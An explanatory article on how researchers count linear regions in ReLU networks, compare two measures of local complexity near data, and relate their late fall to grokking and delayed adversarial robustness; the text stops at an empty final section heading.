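# Linear-region measures of training in neural networks, and whether they depend on piecewise-linear activations

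## What are linear regions, and what are grokking and delayed robustness?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the function fits a set of examples. If its activation function is ReLU, or another made only of straight pieces, the network divides the input space into regions, and on each region the output is an affine map of the input (a linear map plus a constant). Theorists began counting these linear regions to learn how complicated a function a network of a given size could express. More recently, researchers have measured how densely the borders between regions lie around data points, a quantity called local complexity, and have treated a late fall in that density as a sign of two delayed changes. One is grokking, in which a network becomes able to handle new examples long after it has fitted the training examples. The other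 is delayed robustness, in which a network becomes resistant late in training to inputs that an attacker has altered to cause errors.

### How a ReLU network comes to be piecewise affine

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. The result, w·x + b, is the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron then applies its activation function to the pre-activation and outputs the result. ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the activation function max(0, z), which leaves a positive pre-activation unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Neurons that share the same inputs form a layer, and in a deep network each layer after the first takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs.

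Suppose that for some input x one writes down which neurons are active, meaning that their pre-activation is positive. For that input an active ReLU does nothing and an inactive one multiplies by zero, and both operations are linear. With one hidden layer the output is

f(x) = W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where W₁ and W₂ hold the weights, b₁ and b₂ the biases, and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. Multiplying out gives a slope A = W₂DW₁ and a constant b = W₂Db₁ + b₂. Further layers bring in further matrices of the same kind, and a chain of affine maps is still affine. A and b can change only where an entry of D changes, and for that some pre-activation has to pass through zero. Hence the form in which Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, write the whole network: f(x) = A_ω x + b_ω for every x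 in the region ω.

For example, a network with one input and three neurons can compute f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2). The pre-activations are x, x − 1 and x − 2, so the neurons switch on at x = 0, 1 and 2.

| Interval | Active neurons | f(x) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| x < 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0 < x < 1 | first | x | 1 |
| 1 < x < 2 | first and second | x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x | −1 |
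| x > 2 | all three | (2 − x) + (x − 2) = 0 | 0 |

The graph is flat except for a tent of height 1, and it has four linear regions. The activation pattern is the record of which neurons are active, here 000, 100, 110 and 111 from left to right. The region borders are the points 0, 1 and 2, and the four intervals form the spline partition (a spline is a function pieced together from simple ones). A first-layer neuron switches at a point when there is one input, along a straight line when there are two, and along a hyperplane when there are more. A neuron in a later layer switches along a surface that is flat inside each region of the earlier layers but can bend at their borders. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) call these surfaces bent hyperplanes in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*.

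A classifier's decision boundary, the set of inputs at which its answer changes, is different from a region border. If a classifier puts x in class A when the tent is higher than 1/2 and in class B otherwise, its decision boundary consists of the points 0.5 and 1.5, each in the middle of a region. The slope changes at the region borders 0, 1 and 2 without a change of class.

A neuron can also switch on or off without changing the function's slope. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere. At zero, one neuron turns on and the other turns off, so the activation pattern changes, but the graph is a single straight line. Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, set such cases aside, arguing that neighbouring patterns share a slope only for a vanishing fraction of parameter settings. But Hanin and Rolnick mention a case that doesn't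 depend on exact parameter values. When the ReLUs zero out an entire layer, earlier layers can't affect the output, and many activation regions merge into one linear region. This matters later because one of the two measures of local complexity uses only the signs of pre-activations.

In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) found six non-equivalent definitions of a linear region in use. Two refer to activation patterns, and four refer only to the function that the network computes. The tent has four regions if a region must be connected and three if it need not be, since both end pieces compute the constant 0. Exact counting is hard under any of these definitions. Stargalla and colleagues prove that it is #P-hard even for networks with one hidden layer, which means that no known method runs in polynomial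 time and most theorists expect none. With two hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-hard. Researchers who want to track regions as a large network trains therefore have to use an estimate, usually a local one.

### From the largest possible count to density near the data

*Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) traces the study of linear regions to a 1989 analysis of two-layer networks by Makhoul and colleagues. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) established the subject for deep networks, using the number of regions to measure a model's flexibility. A network with N neurons has at most 2^N activation patterns, and so at most 2^N regions. A single hidden layer with few inputs has far fewer. With one input, n neurons give at most n + 1 regions, so the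 tent, with three neurons and four regions, has the maximum.

Stacking neurons in layers can produce far more regions than placing them side by side. If the tent is made twice as high, it maps the interval from 0 to 2 onto itself twice, once going up and once coming down. When its output is fed into a second copy of the same layer, that layer runs through its whole shape twice, so the graph has two peaks. After k layers there are 2^k + 2 regions from 3k neurons. Ten layers give 1,026 regions, while thirty neurons side by side give at most 31. Montúfar and colleagues describe this as folding, because each layer lays several parts of the input space on top of one another, and whatever the later layers compute is then repeated in every part. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) has a version with four neurons per layer that reaches 4^L regions after L layers. However, according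 to *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), shallow networks have the larger maximum number of regions when the input has more dimensions than the network has neurons.

These results show what some choices of weights can do, but small changes to those weights can undo the effect. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a sawtooth network of the folding kind, and the partition became much simpler. Montúfar and colleagues had correctly pointed out that a sufficiently small perturbation never lowers the number of regions, but when the regions are tiny, the perturbation may have to be very small.

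Hanin and Rolnick proved that in a network with random initial weights, the average number of regions along a line segment grows in proportion to the number of neurons, regardless of how the neurons are arranged in layers. To create many regions, a neuron has to switch on and off many times along the line, and a typical pre-activation does not oscillate enough for that. Their companion paper extends the argument to more dimensions. With N neurons and d inputs, the average count is on the order of N^d/d!, whatever the depth. For three layers of twenty neurons, a two-dimensional slice through the input space should hold about 60²/2 = 1,800 regions, while the upper limit is 2^60, or more than 10^18. Hanin and Rolnick found counts of about this size at initialisation and little change over twenty passes through MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. Networks that had to memorise random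 labels did not have many more regions.

In the same work on typical networks, Hanin and Rolnick measured two properties of the borders between regions: the amount of border per unit volume of input space (length per area in two dimensions, area per volume in three) and the distance from a point to the nearest border. For a ReLU network, that distance is the absolute value of a neuron's pre-activation divided by the length of the pre-activation's gradient, minimized over all neurons. In their MNIST experiments, the distance averaged between 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training. They also suggested that it is linked to robustness, because two inputs closer together than the typical distance to a border probably share a region, and so probably share a class. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it can fail, as in the tent classifier, where the input 0.45 is 0.45 away from the nearest region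 border and only 0.05 away from the decision boundary.

Another weakness of averaging over the whole input space is that data occupy very little of it. If all the inputs that matter to the tent lie between 1.4 and 1.6, the function has no border there. If they lie between 0.9 and 1.1, there is one border in an interval of length 0.2, a density of five per unit length, although the network and its total of four regions are the same. Tiwari and Konidaris (2022), in *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning*, made a related objection to the theory of random networks, which assumes inputs spread over a full-dimensional volume. Images of faces, for example, vary along far fewer directions than they have pixels, so they re-derived the bounds for borders on such a lower-dimensional surface. Local complexity is measured only around data points. Humayun and colleagues count the neurons whose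 pre-activation changes sign within a small neighbourhood of a point (the crossing count), while Patel and Montúfar use the expected amount of border per unit volume near the data when the biases carry a little noise (the border density).

### Late generalisation and late robustness

A network's accuracy on new examples usually rises roughly in step with its accuracy on the training set, then levels off. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported an exception in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer (the architecture behind current language models) on tables of arithmetic, such as division modulo 97. They represented each of the 97 numbers as a bare symbol, so the network had to infer how the numbers relate from the equations alone. When they trained it on half of the table, its accuracy on that half was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising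 to the other half until about 100,000 steps, and its accuracy there approached 100% only near 1,000,000 steps.

This late generalisation is called grokking. Power and colleagues chose the settings of that run to show how late it can begin, and switched off weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights that helped generalisation more than anything else they tried. The delay was typical of training sets close to the smallest from which the network could generalise. With more data, the two accuracy curves were closer together. Grokking is not limited to arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks, guided by an explanation based on the overall size of the weights.

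Delayed robustness is tested with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Humayun and colleagues take from Madry and colleagues, is a standard way to find them. The attacker computes how the network's error changes with each coordinate of the input, moves every coordinate by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the error, and repeats. If a step takes a coordinate further than a limit ε from its original value, the attacker "projects" it back to the limit. On the tent classifier, take the input 0.6, which belongs to class A, with ε = 0.15 and α = 0.1. The slope there is 1, so a step to the left lowers the tent. The first step moves the input to 0.5. The second moves it to 0.4, which is beyond the limit, so the projection returns it to 0.45. The tent's height there is 0.45, and the classifier's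 answer changes to class B.

PGD can also fail to find an alteration that works. At −0.1 the slope is zero, so the attack never leaves its starting point, even though with ε = 0.7 it could reach class A at 0.6. Accuracy under PGD is therefore an upper limit on accuracy under the worst possible alteration.

Throughout training, Humayun and colleagues made new adversarial examples from the test data, with ε from 0.03 to 0.20, and measured accuracy on them. One of their networks was a ResNet18, a common image classifier with eighteen layers, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR10 without its usual batch normalisation layers. Its accuracy on adversarial examples began to climb only after about 10,000 steps, and by 200,000 steps it had almost reached the accuracy on unaltered test images. They call this delayed robustness and regard it as a form of grokking, hence the "always" in their title.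 It is still worth distinguishing from grokking on ordinary test data, because the ResNet18 had learned to classify ordinary test images long before it became resistant to attack.

In both cases, the usual curves give little warning. In the modular division run, accuracy on the held-out equations hardly changes between 1,000 and 100,000 steps, so someone watching it would have no reason to continue training. A progress measure is a number that does change during such a stretch. Humayun and colleagues take the term from Barak and colleagues, who also require the number to have a causal link to the state of training. Humayun and colleagues propose the crossing count around data points as a progress measure, and report that its final fall always came before delayed generalisation or delayed robustness began. This timing alone does not establish a causal link, and they acknowledge that they do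 not quite understand why region borders first gather around the training data and later move away.

Linear regions exist because ReLU has a kink at zero, but many networks have no kinks. Transformers often use GELU, a smooth approximation of ReLU, so their input space does not divide into flat pieces. Humayun and colleagues nevertheless applied the same count to the GELU layers of a transformer learning modular addition, and saw a similar late fall. The count can still be computed there, since a pre-activation changes sign whatever function comes after it, but the sign change no longer marks the boundary of a linear region. Grokking also occurs outside neural networks. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports it in Gaussian processes and in linear regression, which computes a single affine map of its features at every step of fitting. Researchers are therefore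 using a measure based on kinks to describe training in general, and it is not obvious what it measures in models without them.

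## How is local complexity measured?

The crossing count and the border density both describe the region borders around a data point. The crossing count depends only on where neurons switch, while the border density also depends on how steeply their pre-activations change. Writing the same function with different weights can therefore change the border density without changing the crossing count.

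### The crossing count

To compute the crossing count at a point x, Humayun and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Choose P random directions v₁, …, v_P, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another.
2. Step a distance r from x both ways along each direction, which gives the 2P points x + r v_p and x − r v_p.
3. Run the network on all 2P points and record the pre-activation of every neuron at each of them.
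4. In each layer, count the neurons whose pre-activation is positive at some of the points and negative at others.
5. Add up the counts of all the layers.

Their usual settings are r = 0.005 and P = 25, so each data point requires running the network fifty times. They average the result over about a thousand training images, and separately over test images and random points. The method is fast enough for large networks. For a ResNet18 trained on the full ImageNet dataset, measuring 1,000 points took about 28 seconds on one graphics card.

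The 2P points are the corners of a shape that is a diamond in two dimensions and an octahedron in three. A first-layer neuron's border is flat, so it cuts through the shape exactly when there are corners on both sides of it. Checking the corners therefore finds every first-layer neuron that switches inside the shape.

For example, suppose a layer has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three neurons, A, B and C, with pre-activations x₁, x₂ − 0.5 and x₁ + x₂ − 0.25. If the data point is (0.1, 0) and the directions are the two axes, the corners of the diamond are (0.1 ± r, 0) and (0.1, ±r). The table lists the range of each pre-activation over the four corners, and the number of linear regions inside the diamond if all three neurons affect the output.

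| r | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Crossing count | Regions in the diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.15 | −0.55 to −0.45 | −0.20 to −0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | −0.10 to 0.30 | −0.70 to −0.30 | −0.35 to 0.05 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.6 | −0.50 to 0.70 | −1.10 to 0.10 | −0.75 to 0.45 | 3 | 5 |

The crossing count doesn't measure the number of regions, which also depends on whether the borders cross one another inside the diamond. If the diamond has many dimensions, ten flat borders can divide it into as few as 11 regions or as many as 1,024. Humayun and colleagues use the number of borders as a proxy for the number of regions because more borders allow more regions.

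The choice of directions also affects which neurons are detected. At r = 0.12, the axis directions detect neuron A and miss neuron C. Turning the directions by 45 degrees reverses this, but the count is still 1.

With hundreds of input dimensions, most random directions run almost parallel to any given border, so a step of length r brings the point only slightly closer to it. A rough calculation, not from the paper, shows the size of the effect. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, a step in the best of 25 random directions typically brings the point closer to a given first-layer border by about 8% of the step's length. With r = 0.005, the method would therefore detect borders up to about 0.0004 away. Raising P to 100 would increase the 8% only to about 10%.

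This fits a test that Humayun and colleagues ran on an untrained network with 784 inputs and 18 layers of 100 neurons. The count rose with P but levelled off, so they concluded that low-dimensional neighbourhoods can be good enough. When they increased r instead, the count rose and varied less from place to place, because a larger neighbourhood is less local.

### The approximation in deeper layers

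A neuron in a deeper layer switches along a surface that can bend, so the corners are no longer enough to determine whether that surface crosses the neighbourhood. The method carries the 2P corners forward to the input of each layer and treats their convex hull (the smallest convex shape that contains them) as if it were the whole neighbourhood. *Training Dynamics of Deep Network Linear Regions* (2023) presents an earlier form of the count, which also counts crossings with this hull at deeper layers rather than with the neighbourhood itself.

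The method can miss borders that lie between the corners. Suppose that a neuron in the next layer has the pre-activation f(x) − 0.75, where f is the tent function of the previous section, with its peak of 1 at x = 1. The neuron switches on at x = 0.75 and off at x = 1.25. For the data point x = 1 and r = 0.5, the two corners are 0.5 and 1.5. The tent has height 0.5 at both corners, so the pre-activation is −0.25 at both, and the method misses the two borders.

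The crossing count can underestimate the number of neurons that switch inside the neighbourhood, but it cannot overestimate it. If a neuron's pre-activation is positive at one corner and negative at another, it must pass through zero somewhere between them, because the network is continuous. The count is exact when no neuron in an earlier layer switches inside the neighbourhood, since the earlier layers then compute one affine map, which sends the hull of the corners to the hull of their images. So in a plain ReLU network, a total count of zero always means that the whole neighbourhood lies in one linear region. With the usual settings, though, the neighbourhood extends in only 25 of the input's dimensions.

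A smaller r leaves less room for bends. To find out how small r should be, Humayun and colleagues measured how much the layers of a trained convolutional network distort the neighbourhoods of 1,000 CIFAR10 images. They linked each corner of a neighbourhood to every other corner except the opposite one, then averaged the lengths of the shortest paths from each corner to the one farthest from it. With a large r, this average grew almost exponentially from layer to layer, but it changed little for r up to 0.014, which is well above the usual 0.005. In a ResNet18, the layers shrank the neighbourhoods instead, and the change was again small for r up to 0.014.

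However, this test measures stretching, which alone does not make the count inaccurate. An affine map could make a neighbourhood a hundred times larger and the count would still be exact. Bending causes missed borders, as in the tent, so the limit of 0.014 is only indirect evidence that the count is accurate.

### Comparison with an exact method

A more direct check is to compare the count with the true partition. This is possible on flat two-dimensional slices through the input space, such as the plane through three training images. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that finds every region in a polygon on such a slice. Each first-layer neuron switches along a straight line in the slice. The algorithm finds all the points where these lines meet each other or the polygon's edge, joins neighbouring points along each line, and traces the smallest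 closed loops, each of which encloses one region of the first layer. Within each region the first layer is a single affine map, so every second-layer neuron also switches along a straight line there, and the algorithm divides the region in the same way. It repeats this for each layer.

The number of intersections and regions grows at most in proportion to the square of the number of lines. SplineCam found 132,000 regions in 134 seconds for a network with one layer of 1,000 neurons and 8,002 inputs. It took about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions for VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. SplineCam requires piecewise-linear activations, because otherwise there are no straight lines to trace. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) leaves extending it efficiently to slices of more than two dimensions for future research.

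For the comparison, Humayun and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer, on MNIST for 100,000 steps. The network had depth 3 and width 200. At 20 checkpoints, they computed the crossing count around 500 training images and used SplineCam to count the linear regions around the same images, with a radius of 0.001 for both. The two curves followed a similar trend, each with two descents.

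Only the trends can be compared, because SplineCam counted regions in two dimensions, while the crossing method counted neurons in 25 dimensions. The trend matters most for a progress measure. But the comparison covers only one shallow ReLU network, at a fifth of the usual radius, where the approximation should be most accurate. It provides little evidence about absolute values or about networks with dozens of layers.

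They also compared the two methods on a smaller network with two inputs, where SplineCam can find the whole partition. They computed the crossing count at each point of a 300 × 300 grid. High counts traced the exact borders when r was small, and gave a blurred picture of where borders were dense when r was larger.

In another test, they computed the count at the origin for a 50-layer linear network with all biases set to zero, so that every neuron's border passes through that point. The method found every border for every r, even with P = 2. But in a linear network without biases, opposite corners around the origin always have opposite pre-activations, so every neuron changes sign between them unless both pre-activations are exactly zero. The method was therefore almost certain to find every border, and the result confirms the code more than the approximation.

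Whether the second descent appears can also depend on the radius, r. Humayun and colleagues generally found similar changes during training for large and small neighbourhoods, but in their shallowest MNIST network the second descent appeared with a larger r and not with a smaller one. They took this to mean that some regions very close to the training images survive late in training. Measuring at a single radius can therefore miss a change that happens at another distance. Absolute counts are also not comparable between networks measured with different radii. For a ResNet18 trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Humayun and colleagues used r = 0.0001.

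### The border density

The crossing count gives a border just inside the radius full weight and a border just outside it none. Patel and Montúfar avoid this sharp cut-off by letting the borders move. They add a random number to every bias in the network, drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Changing a bias shifts the neuron's border, while changing a weight would also turn it. For each draw they consider how much border lies inside a small ball around x. They average this over the draws, divide by the volume of the ball, and let the ball shrink to a point:

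f(x) = lim(ε→0) E[amount of border within ε of x] / (volume of a ball of radius ε).

The network's border density is the average of f(x) over the data distribution. The noise is necessary because a border has no thickness. Without noise, a small enough ball around almost any point would contain no border.

A single neuron with one input shows how to calculate f. Patel and Montúfar write its pre-activation as wx − β, with the bias subtracted, so the border where the neuron switches is at x = β/w. With noise, β becomes a random number b, and the border b/w lies within ε of x when b lies within |w|ε of wx. For small ε, this has probability of about 2ε|w|ρ(wx), where ρ is the bell curve that describes b. Dividing by 2ε, the length of the interval around x, gives f(x) = |w|ρ(wx).

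Their Theorem 2 extends this to a whole network:

LC ≈ Σᵢ E[ ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ · ρᵢ(zᵢ(x)) · 1(neuron i affects the output at x) ].

The sum is over all neurons, and the average E is over both the data and the noise. Summing over neurons is valid because the borders of any two neurons overlap only in a set of negligible size. Here zᵢ(x) is the pre-activation of neuron i before the bias is subtracted.

The gradient length ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ replaces |w|. It is the rate at which the pre-activation changes when the input moves in the steepest direction. For a neuron in a deeper layer, it depends on which earlier neurons are active. If the network has one neuron in each of two hidden layers, with weights w₁ and w₂, the gradient of the second-layer neuron is w₁w₂ where the first-layer neuron is active and zero elsewhere.

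The factor ρᵢ(zᵢ(x)) is the height at zᵢ(x) of a bell curve centred on the neuron's bias βᵢ, with standard deviation σ. It is large when the pre-activation zᵢ(x) − βᵢ is close to zero compared with σ, meaning that a slight change of bias could move the border to x. A neuron whose pre-activation is many σ away from zero contributes almost nothing.

The last factor is 1 if at least one chain of active neurons leads from neuron i to the output, and 0 otherwise. It excludes neurons cut off from the output by a layer in which every ReLU is off. The crossing count includes these neurons. Patel and Montúfar leave the factor out when they estimate the border density, so they compute an upper bound. The difference is probably small, since in an MLP of reasonable width on MNIST they found no neurons that the factor would exclude.

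Patel and Montúfar estimate the formula by drawing several sets of noisy biases and averaging over points in the test set. This requires the gradient of every neuron, whereas the crossing count needs only the pre-activations. On CIFAR10 and Imagenette, they found that the estimate took a lot of computation and memory, and their results there are limited. But the formula is useful for mathematical analysis, and they use it to derive bounds that connect the border density with robustness.

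### The effect of the bias noise

In the border density, σ has a role similar to that of the radius r. Patel and Montúfar illustrate this by mapping f(x) with σ = 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1 for a network trained to reproduce a grey-scale picture of a rabbit.

The same three values of σ give very different results for neuron C of the earlier example. At the point (0.1, 0), its pre-activation is −0.15 and its gradient has length √2. If the neuron affects the output, its term in the sum is about 0.0000003 for σ = 0.025, 0.125 for σ = 0.05 and 1.8 for σ = 0.1. The neuron's border is 0.106 away from the point in all three cases.

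As σ approaches zero, f(x) vanishes except in a shrinking zone around the borders, where it becomes very large. If σ is much larger than the pre-activations, the bell curve is almost flat and every neuron has nearly the same value of ρ, so f(x) is approximately the sum of the gradient lengths divided by √(2π)σ. The border density then depends only on how steep the pre-activations are, regardless of where the borders are. Patel and Montúfar plotted the sum of gradient lengths by itself and found that it looked much like the original pattern of regions. Steep pre-activations and dense borders therefore occurred in the same places in that network, but this need not hold in others. When they added noise to the weights as well as the biases, the map of f(x) was qualitatively similar.

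### Where the two measures part

Humayun and colleagues note in *SplineCam* that different weights can produce the same network function. For example, multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged for every input, because ReLU(10z)/10 = ReLU(z). Since 10z has the same sign as z, the neuron also switches at the same inputs, so the regions and the crossing count stay the same.

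The border density at a fixed σ does change. The following table applies Theorem 2 to neuron C at (0.1, 0), with σ = 0.05. The calculation is an illustration and comes from neither paper.

| Factor applied to incoming weights and bias | Gradient length | Pre-activation | Distance to border | Typical shift of border due to noise | Term in the border density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.141 | −0.015 | 0.106 | 0.354 | 1.08 |
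| 1 | 1.41 | −0.15 | 0.106 | 0.0354 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 14.1 | −1.5 | 0.106 | 0.00354 | less than 10⁻¹⁹⁰ |

The same noise in the bias typically moves the border by σ divided by the gradient length. This is often enough to reach the data point when the weights are small, but when they are large, the point is thirty times as far away as the border typically moves. Multiplying σ by the same factor as the weights would restore the value of 0.125 in every row. Setting each neuron's noise level in proportion to its gradient length would therefore remove the difference.

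The effect on a whole dataset depends on where the data lie. A smaller shift makes the distribution of the border's position narrower and taller, which raises the border density at points very close to the border and lowers it at points further away. These changes roughly cancel if the data are spread evenly across the border, but not if the data lie away from it, as region migration is said to cause. In that case, growing weights could lower the border density late in training even if no border had moved. They could not lower the crossing count in this way.

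The crossing count depends on the radius r, which is a distance in the input space. Multiplying all the inputs by 10 and dividing the first-layer weights by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but the borders are then ten times further from the data, so a count with the same r includes fewer of them. Comparisons between datasets therefore require inputs on a common scale, whichever measure is used.

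### Borders that hardly bend the function

Another objection is that neither measure reflects how much the slope changes at a border. If the outgoing weights of the tent network are divided by 100, the tent is only 0.01 high and the function is almost flat, but it still has the same four regions. The crossing count and the border density are both unchanged. The density stays the same because its gradient factor describes the neuron's pre-activation and excludes the outgoing weight, which determines how much the neuron's switch affects the output.

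Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, tested whether this matters in trained networks. They took 1,024 training images from CIFAR10, made eight versions of each by shifting it around a small circle, and joined the versions by straight lines into a closed path through the input space. They then counted the linear regions along each path. Within a region, every pre-activation is an affine function of the distance travelled, so the algorithm can solve for the distance at which each one reaches zero. The smallest of these distances gives the next border. The algorithm steps just across it and repeats the calculation, finding every region longer than a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. Earlier methods sampled points at equal intervals, which can skip small regions.

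On the same paths, they measured what they call absolute deviation. For each straight piece of a path, they drew a straight line between the network's outputs at the two ends and computed the area between this line and the actual output. A function that has many regions but stays nearly straight has a small absolute deviation. Between x = 0 and x = 2, the absolute deviation is 1 for the tent and 0.01 for the flattened tent, although both have the same number of regions.

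Gamba and colleagues trained two kinds of image classifier, VGG8 and ResNet18, in a range of settings and found little correlation between the number of regions on a path and the path's absolute deviation. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the paths had the same order on both measures, was between −0.15 and 0.27.

They then replaced some or all of the training labels with random ones, so that the network had to learn a more irregular function. For both kinds of classifier, absolute deviation was higher than in a network trained on correct labels on at least 99% of paths. The number of regions was higher on 78% to 100% of paths for ResNet18, but on almost none for VGG8. The region count therefore rose with task difficulty in ResNet18 but fell in VGG8.

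In another experiment they trained ResNet18s of increasing width on data with 20% wrong labels. The test error first fell, then rose to a peak at about the width where the network could fit every training label, and fell again for wider networks. Absolute deviation peaked at the same width and then fell with the test error. The number of regions kept growing with width, but neighbouring regions in the wider networks computed increasingly similar functions.

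These results are a strong reason not to use the number of regions to rank different networks by complexity. They bear less directly on local complexity as a progress measure, which tracks changes over time in a fixed architecture. Gamba and colleagues compared trained networks, along with their untrained starting points, but did not follow the counts through the long late phase of training in which grokking occurs. Their paths between visibly shifted images are also much longer than the radius of 0.005 around a single point.

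Even within one training run, a falling count near the data shows only that fewer neurons switch there. The function may have become straighter, or it may have lost borders that hardly bent it while keeping those that did. It may also become nearly straight without losing any borders, if the slopes on either side of each border become nearly equal. Averaging over bias noise does not remove this ambiguity, because it smooths the positions of the borders but ignores how much the function bends at each one. Telling these cases apart would require recording a measure such as absolute deviation at the same points and checkpoints as the count.

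## What happens to local complexity when a ReLU network is trained for a long time?

Over a long training run, the crossing count around data points usually falls, rises, then falls again. *Training Dynamics of Deep Network Linear Regions* (2023) first reported this pattern. The 2024 follow-up by Humayun and colleagues added adversarial examples to the experiments and linked the final fall to delayed robustness.

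### Two descents and an ascent

The clearest example is a four-layer MLP of width 200, which Humayun and colleagues trained on 1,000 MNIST images for 100,000 steps. Each step used 200 images, so the run made 20,000 passes through the training set. They also trained convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters all over an image, on CIFAR10 and on CIFAR100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They trained ResNet18s on CIFAR10 and Imagenette. They used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, and applied weight decay only to the MNIST MLPs, at a strength of 0.01. Batch normalisation, which they left out, prevented or greatly delayed the late change.

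Local complexity falls at first, by an amount that depends on the network's initial weights and width. The fall is hardly visible in a narrow MLP, which starts with very few region borders near the data, and it doesn't occur in a network whose initial weights are eight times the usual size.

Borders then accumulate around the data. Humayun and colleagues saw this ascent in all their experiments and write that it generally lasts until the network has fitted the training set. The timing of the phases relative to accuracy varied between experiments. In the CNNs on CIFAR10, training and test accuracy peaked during the ascent. In the MNIST MLPs with ordinary initial weights, both peaked during the first descent, so the ascent can't have made those networks accurate. The training error may still be shrinking during the ascent, since it can do so even after the network classifies every image correctly.

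The new borders also form in different places in the MNIST networks and the CNNs. In the MNIST networks, the number of borders rose sharply around training images but not around test images or random points. In the CNNs, the counts around training and test images were almost the same throughout training, so the borders became denser around natural images in general.

In the second descent, the count falls around both training and test images. For the MNIST network, this descent began at about 10,000 steps, or 2,000 passes through the training set, and accuracy on adversarial examples began to rise at about the same time. The CNNs on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 also had two clear descents. The ResNet18 on Imagenette reached a very high count during its ascent, even though the count was measured in neighbourhoods with a fiftieth of the usual radius. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) objects that local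 complexity is sensitive to settings that researchers must tune for each architecture, and the radius is one such setting.

*Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* had already shown part of this sequence. It tracked an upper bound on the number of linear regions around training, test and random points for twenty epochs. The bound tended to fall for several epochs and then rise. Twenty epochs cover at most the first two phases, which may be why nobody had reported the third.

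### Region migration

Humayun and colleagues tested whether the borders that leave the area around the data spread into the empty parts of the input space, away from any image. They computed the count around points drawn at random from the whole range of possible inputs, and it fell there as well.

They then used SplineCam, the exact method for two-dimensional slices, on a plane through three MNIST training images. Before the second descent, borders were dense around the images. Afterwards, each image lay in a large region, and a dense band of borders ran along the decision boundary. They call this change region migration. The function was also steepest in that band. This makes sense because a classifier that is nearly flat around each image has to change its output from one class to another over a short distance, and a piecewise affine function can change slope only at a border.

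Their most direct counts come from the MLP whose initial weights they had multiplied by eight. At step 95,381, they counted the linear regions in four windows of equal area, two around the decision boundary and two away from it.

| Position of the window | Linear regions |
|---|---|
| Around the decision boundary | 123,156 |
| Around the decision boundary | 88,362 |
| Away from the decision boundary | 33,273 |
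| Away from the decision boundary | 32,018 |

On average, windows around the boundary held 3.2 times as many regions as windows away from it. The region borders are therefore concentrated near the boundary, but a single checkpoint can't show that they moved there. Humayun and colleagues infer the movement by comparing, by eye, slices of the same plane at different training steps. The windows away from the boundary still held more than 30,000 regions each, so the network was far from computing a single affine map between the boundaries.

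Deeper layers contribute more to the band than shallow ones. In a six-layer MLP, the slices for the deeper layers had large empty regions around the images, with borders packed along the decision boundary. A deeper neuron's border can bend to follow a curved decision boundary, while a first-layer neuron's border is flat.

The final arrangement isn't stable either. With the scaled initial weights, the concentration of borders around the decision boundary rose and fell periodically. Robustness did too, and the boundaries were sharpest when it peaked. A measurement at a single late step therefore depends partly on where it falls in this cycle.

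### Does the fall come first?

If the second descent always precedes delayed generalisation or delayed robustness, as Humayun and colleagues claim, someone watching the count could tell in advance that more training would help.

How far the fall in the count precedes the rise in robustness is less clear. In the MNIST run, both begin at "approximately" 10,000 steps. On their project page, Humayun and colleagues say the network becomes robust as soon as the partition changes, which suggests almost no lead. For the ResNet18 on CIFAR10, they say the count changes before robustness rises, but they don't state the interval.

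In the runs with scaled initial weights, which follow the experiments of Liu and colleagues, even accuracy on ordinary test images is delayed. *Training Dynamics of Deep Network Linear Regions* describes a second peak in these runs. The count rises, dips, rises again right before generalisation begins, and then falls for good. An observer who took the first dip for the second descent would have been early, and one who waited for the final fall might have learned little that the test accuracy did not already show. To judge the claim, one would need the lead time in each run and a rule for deciding when a descent has begun, fixed before looking at the accuracy curves.

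There is also no accepted explanation for the delay. A classifier's output changes most at its decision boundary, and from approximation theory one would expect a flexible spline to have most of its pieces where the function bends most. Humayun and colleagues point out that this explains the final arrangement but not why the network reaches it thousands of steps after fitting the data. All their evidence comes from networks trained with Adam, and they leave other optimisers to future work.

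### What brings the change forward or delays it

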